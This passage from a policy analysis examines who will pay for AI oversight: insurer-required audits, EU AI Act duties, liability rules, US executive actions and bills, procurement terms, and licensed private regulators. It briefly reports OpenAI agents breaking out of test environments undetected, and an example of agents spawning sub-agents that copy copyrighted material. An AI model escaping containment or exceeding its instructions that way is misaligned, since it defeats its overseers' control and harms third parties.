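Insurers will probably decide what kind of evidence to ask for based on the size of the policy. A small company's $5,000 premium cannot cover a $50,000 audit, so its insurer will use a questionnaire or an automated check. Questionnaires are cheap but unreliable, because customers misunderstand the questions or give false answers, and the answers soon go out of date. Cyber insurers now also scan a company's systems from outside, which takes minutes. These scans cannot show whether an invoice agent has permission to pay new suppliers, so insurers will need another source of information about agents.

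For large policies, insurers' demands favour audits, with a full examination at renewal and shorter tests in between. Trout and colleagues recommend this for the next few years, and AIUC-1 already works this way. An audit gives the insurer a result before it commits to a policy, and does not require a permanent connection to the company's systems. Yearly renewals also give the auditor regular business. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the insurer should choose the auditor, rather than the insured company.

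But total spending on these audits may be modest. Global premiums for cyber insurance are only about $16 billion a year after decades of growth. If AI insurance reached a tenth of that and audits cost 5% of premiums, auditors would earn $80 million a year in total. Insurers could also do some of this work themselves, as AIUC does with its technical tests. In Bauer's model, customers who can see a firm's insurance terms can tell how good the insurer thinks the firm is, which may make a separate certificate unnecessary.

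Continuous monitoring would suit such a changeable risk better than a yearly audit. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to move towards it by getting data from cloud and model suppliers. That data could include which model a company uses, which tools its agent calls and how often a safety filter blocks a request. An insurer could reach over 80% of deployments through agreements with three model suppliers, but would need many more agreements to reach the same customers through specialist monitoring vendors. Specialists would have a better chance with companies that use several suppliers, or where a claim depends on details the model supplier cannot see, such as who approved a payment.

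Insurers' demands could also weaken when business is good. If the first agent policies produce few claims, more insurers will enter the market and some will offer cover without requiring an audit. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, could prevent this by refusing to back such policies. Trout and colleagues want them to refuse, but say reinsurers have allowed lax standards before.

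## Laws and public purchasing

A government can affect sales of oversight products by imposing duties on companies that use AI, making somebody liable for the harm AI does, attaching conditions to its own purchases, or carrying out its own inspections of AI. Government inspections may take work away from private auditors. Laws are harder for companies to avoid than an insurer's testing requirements, since a company can switch to an insurer that doesn't require tests. However, governments sometimes postpone or weaken laws before they take effect.

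### European duties on suppliers and users

The European Union's AI Act sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess loan applicants. Many of these fall on the *provider*, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who bears it | What it could lead a company to buy |
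|---|---|---|
| Build the system to record events automatically | Provider | Monitoring |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Monitoring, or ordinary storage |
| Build the system so that a person can override or stop it | Provider | Containment |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | Deployer | Training and staff time |
| Watch how it performs in use and report serious incidents | Provider and deployer | Monitoring |
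| Show before sale that it meets the rules | Provider | Often nothing, since many providers can assess themselves |

Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company with the invoice agent has none of these duties. If it used an agent to sift job applications, it would have several, including keeping that agent's logs and putting a competent person in charge of it. The agent's supplier would have to build the logging and the stop button. Many deployers would use what came with the agent, so a specialist might do better selling to the supplier, as AIUC did with ElevenLabs.

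Auditors have less to gain. Outside bodies mainly examine some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which already need outside approval.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 the EU moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A company facing the first deadline that had planned to spend $180,000 a year on Microsoft's Agent 365 solely to comply could save $240,000 by waiting the extra 16 months.

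The evidence that buyers waited is weak. Gartner cut its forecast of 2027 spending on AI observability and governance by 18.9%, which the delay might explain. But the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, a month before the earlier forecast, so Gartner could already have allowed for it. The forecast also covers much more than Europe.

The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began in August 2026. The Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, so private evaluators may get some of the work. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators, but exempts developers who search and find none qualified. Because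 of this exemption, a shortage of evaluators reduces the spending that would help fund more of them.

### Paying for harm to others

In the earlier example, the company facing a possible $2 million loss spent $100,000 on protection when it bore the whole loss, but only $41,000 when outsiders bore half. Making the company liable for the outsiders' half should raise its spending to $100,000, but only if the outsiders can win in court.

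Lawsuits over what an AI agent has done may be difficult to win. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because software has no legal personality. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool.

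Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look at how the agent worked. The way it pursued its goal would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences would stand in for foresight, and its safety architecture would stand in for the care that people took. Under this proposal, a payment limit would help the invoice company defend itself, and the lack of one would help whoever sued it. Courts don't have to accept the proposal, and it doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

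A clear answer to that question could matter as much as liability itself, as the Gordon–Loeb formula shows:

| What the law does | Company's spending on protection | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have no claim | $41,000 | 14% |
| Outsiders can claim, and win half the time | $73,000 | 12% |
| Outsiders can claim, and always win | $100,000 | 10% |
| Outsiders win half the time, but never if the company spent $100,000 | $100,000 | 10% |

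In the last row, meeting the standard costs the company $200,000, including its own expected losses, while falling short costs it about $246,000. The company would meet the standard as long as outsiders could expect to win more than one claim in eight if it fell short. Vendors would therefore gain from a court ruling or law that specified which controls reasonable care requires, even if few victims sued.

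The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if the supplier fails to hand over relevant evidence, so suppliers have good reason to keep detailed records. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the invoice company recover a payment to a fraudster.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework, argues that liability for severe harms is what would give the other obligations consequences. It points out that the framework states liability as a single principle and leaves the difficult task of writing a usable standard to others.

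### Who would inspect American developers

Most of the new American measures concern the companies that train models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking them to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, has no role under the order. Since the government does the testing, the order creates no direct demand for private audits.

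In September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord under which each company would set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

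In October the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, it must have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

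This is the clearest case so far of a government creating demand for private AI audits, but the demand is small. If each of the six companies paid for a team of 20 at $500,000 a person, auditors would earn $60 million a year. The terms also encourage companies to choose an auditor quickly rather than carefully. They had about four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, which is as long as the fastest AIUC-1 certification of a single agent takes. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and the companies choose their own auditors. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell agents and the tools to monitor them, have not signed.

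*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ on who would do the evaluating.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would examine the developer |
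|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | Government |
| September accord | Signed, voluntary | A private auditor that the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company |
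| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Mostly the developer itself, which publishes its safety plans and reports incidents |

MONITOR looks best for private auditors, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the June order is less voluntary than it sounds. FRONTIER would also use private verifiers, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, which would make it harder for a verifier to fail a client.

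SAFE would control developers the most but possibly help audit firms the least. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Hugging Face might have had a claim under this rule after the July 2026 break-in. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight, so developers might need better monitoring to prove they complied.

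Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than 20-fold in that time.

These bills are all too uncertain for vendors to plan around yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them required outside audits. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Of the three proposals, only SAFE has formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer.

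The FRONTIER Act's terms have changed a lot since the draft of June 2026, which FPF, a privacy think tank, examined in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. It also counted some events as critical safety incidents even if they harmed nobody, so developers would have needed monitoring good enough to notice near misses. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the first version of the Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to FAI, another think tank, that version would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

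State laws may create demand for audits before federal laws do. So far, however, the laws in California, New York and Illinois have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Developers can do this with their own staff, without buying an outside audit.

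In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports called for compulsory, independent audits and for the government to set the standards. They objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

The government could meet those demands without a private audit industry. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that only about five companies train the most advanced models, and thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than waiting for new audit firms to form. Six evaluators at each company, at $500,000 a person, would cost $15 million a year. The government would still have to recruit people with rare skills, and the institute warns that a rule requiring government tests before release works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with new models.

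Any inspector will need good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under FRONTIER would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. A compulsory audit might therefore lead developers to spend more on monitoring, though they would probably spend most of that money in-house.

### Public bodies and banks as customers

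A government can also set conditions for companies that want to sell to it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, provide human oversight, and stop using systems that did not meet these requirements. Agencies therefore need monitoring for their own systems, which they can ask the supplier to provide. The proposed contract clause on keeping logs after a security incident would work similarly.

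A national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, according to the Arms Control Association. Because of this added risk, a supplier running agents for a federal agency would want to be able to prove what those agents had done. Axios reports that the memorandum also sets deadlines for buying and securing AI across the military and intelligence services, so some of the demand for tools that provide such proof could arrive quickly.

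Purchasing conditions that require monitoring are most likely to lead large suppliers to buy it. A company with a 10% profit margin earns $1 million on a $10 million government contract and can afford $180,000 a year for monitoring. At the same margin, a company with a $1 million contract earns only $100,000 and would do better to withdraw, unless its existing software vendor offered the same monitoring for less.

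The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, gave banks stronger rights over their technology suppliers. If a supplier supports an important function, its contract must let the bank, the bank's appointee and the bank's supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. A bank that used an outside firm's payment agent for such a function would have this right whether or not the AI Act treated the agent as high-risk.

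The rules also let banks share audits. If 20 banks using the same agent each paid $50,000 for their own audit, auditors would earn $1 million, whereas one shared audit would earn $50,000, or $2,500 from each bank. But banks may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for important functions, so a standard certificate can't replace all of the auditors' work. Of the existing requirements, this comes closest to a recurring demand for outside examination of agents, although it wasn't written with agents in mind.

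### British support for suppliers

Since its 2024 market study, the British government has concentrated on improving the supply of AI assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, it announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of testing AI. If the fund were shared equally among the 161 assurance firms the government counted that year, each would receive about £68,000, roughly enough to employ one person for a year. The fund equals about 1% of the market's value as estimated in the 2024 study.

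The fund could produce better tests, which would help buyers who cannot judge quality, but it gives deployers no reason to buy them. Britain has no general law that requires companies to have their AI audited, and its AI Security Institute already tests the most advanced models at public expense. British assurance firms may end up depending on customers abroad, or on banks and other regulated industries at home.

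### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, which combine a legal duty with competition. Under their plan, a government sets the results that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, which could impose fines or demand audits. The regulators compete for clients, so they have a reason to find better and cheaper methods than a government department would.

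The idea has gained some political support. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases, calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models what would make private regulators do good work. In the model, a regulator chooses to be thorough or careless. AI companies see which it chose, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety work lets a company finish sooner but may cause a disaster.

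A government that paid every regulator the same fee would attract careless ones, because carelessness is cheaper. The model compares two other ways to pay:

- With a *bounty*, the regulator gets money only when it catches an unsafe company.
- With a *vigilant incentive*, every regulator gets the money, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

Suppose being thorough costs a regulator $1 million more per client, the government's payment is $1.2 million, and a thorough regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies while a careless one catches none. The model then gives these profits per client, compared with those of a careless regulator that receives no payment:

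| How AI companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Always unsafe | −$0.28 million | $0 | −$0.57 million | $0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $0 |

The last row matters most. A thorough regulator makes companies behave well, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounties. It then becomes careless, and the companies go back to taking risks. With the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while a careless one loses it.

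In the first row, where companies behave safely whatever happens, a careless regulator earns $1 million more per client than a thorough one, so standards can slip until unsafe behaviour returns. Bova and colleagues compare complacent regulators with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

For the vigilant incentive to work, the payment g must satisfy

g > c / (1 − p²)

where c is the extra cost of being thorough and p is the share of unsafe companies that a careless regulator catches anyway. With p = 0, the payment must exceed $1 million. If a careless regulator caught half of them, it would have to exceed $1.33 million, because the careless regulator would more often get to keep the money. A very large payment has its own disadvantage, since it encourages strict regulation even where the risks are low and speed would benefit society more.

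Bova and colleagues find that a regulatory market with vigilant incentives balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation, provided the government can still discover what the regulators missed. That condition is hard to meet. For example, OpenAI's agents were breaking out of test environments two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and outsiders did not know.

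Two other assumptions make the model a poor guide to the most advanced AI. It has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying whoever does best. With only about five developers, each regulator might depend on a single client. The model also matches companies with regulators, whereas Hadfield and Clark's proposal lets companies choose. It therefore omits the danger that companies will shop for a lenient regulator, which did so much damage in Gujarat. The vigilant incentive might discourage leniency, but only if losing the payment hurt a regulator more than losing the client.

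Bova and colleagues also ask whether new private regulators could avoid being bought by AI companies. The question is practical, since OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, a company that tested AI applications. A government that licensed regulators could forbid AI companies from buying them.

### Duties and cheap certificates

A legal duty is a good basis for a market because it applies even in quiet years, when fear of accidents fades, and covers companies that would bear little of the damage themselves. Such duties are part of the reason companies have bought audits of their accounts for more than a century.

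But a duty gives companies no reason to want a good product. Suppose the law protected the company in the liability example from all outsiders' claims if it bought a $10,000 certificate that did nothing to reduce risk. The company would buy the certificate and spend $41,000 on real protection. Its total cost would be about $193,000, compared with $200,000 if it had to spend $100,000 on protection to escape liability. Certifiers would have a dependable market, but the probability of an incident would be 14%, the same as with no liability. Vendors of monitoring and containment would earn less than half as much from this customer.

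This objection is strong because it describes what happened under Gujarat's old rules. It also applies to the September accord, which lets the companies meet the hiring deadline with any external auditor they like. But Gujarat's new rules kept the duty and produced much more honest reports, so the objection is mainly a reason to write the duty differently. A government that did so would have to pay for checks on auditors and act on the auditors' findings.

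Legal duties also help some sellers more than others. The supplier of an agent cannot perform an outside audit that the law requires, but it can build in required logs and a stop button, in which case a specialist may earn nothing. The American measures that would use private firms need auditors for only a handful of developers, while the European duties that apply to many deployers mostly require product features. Neither covers the invoice company, so any legal pressure on it to buy oversight will have to come from a lawsuit or a customer's contract.
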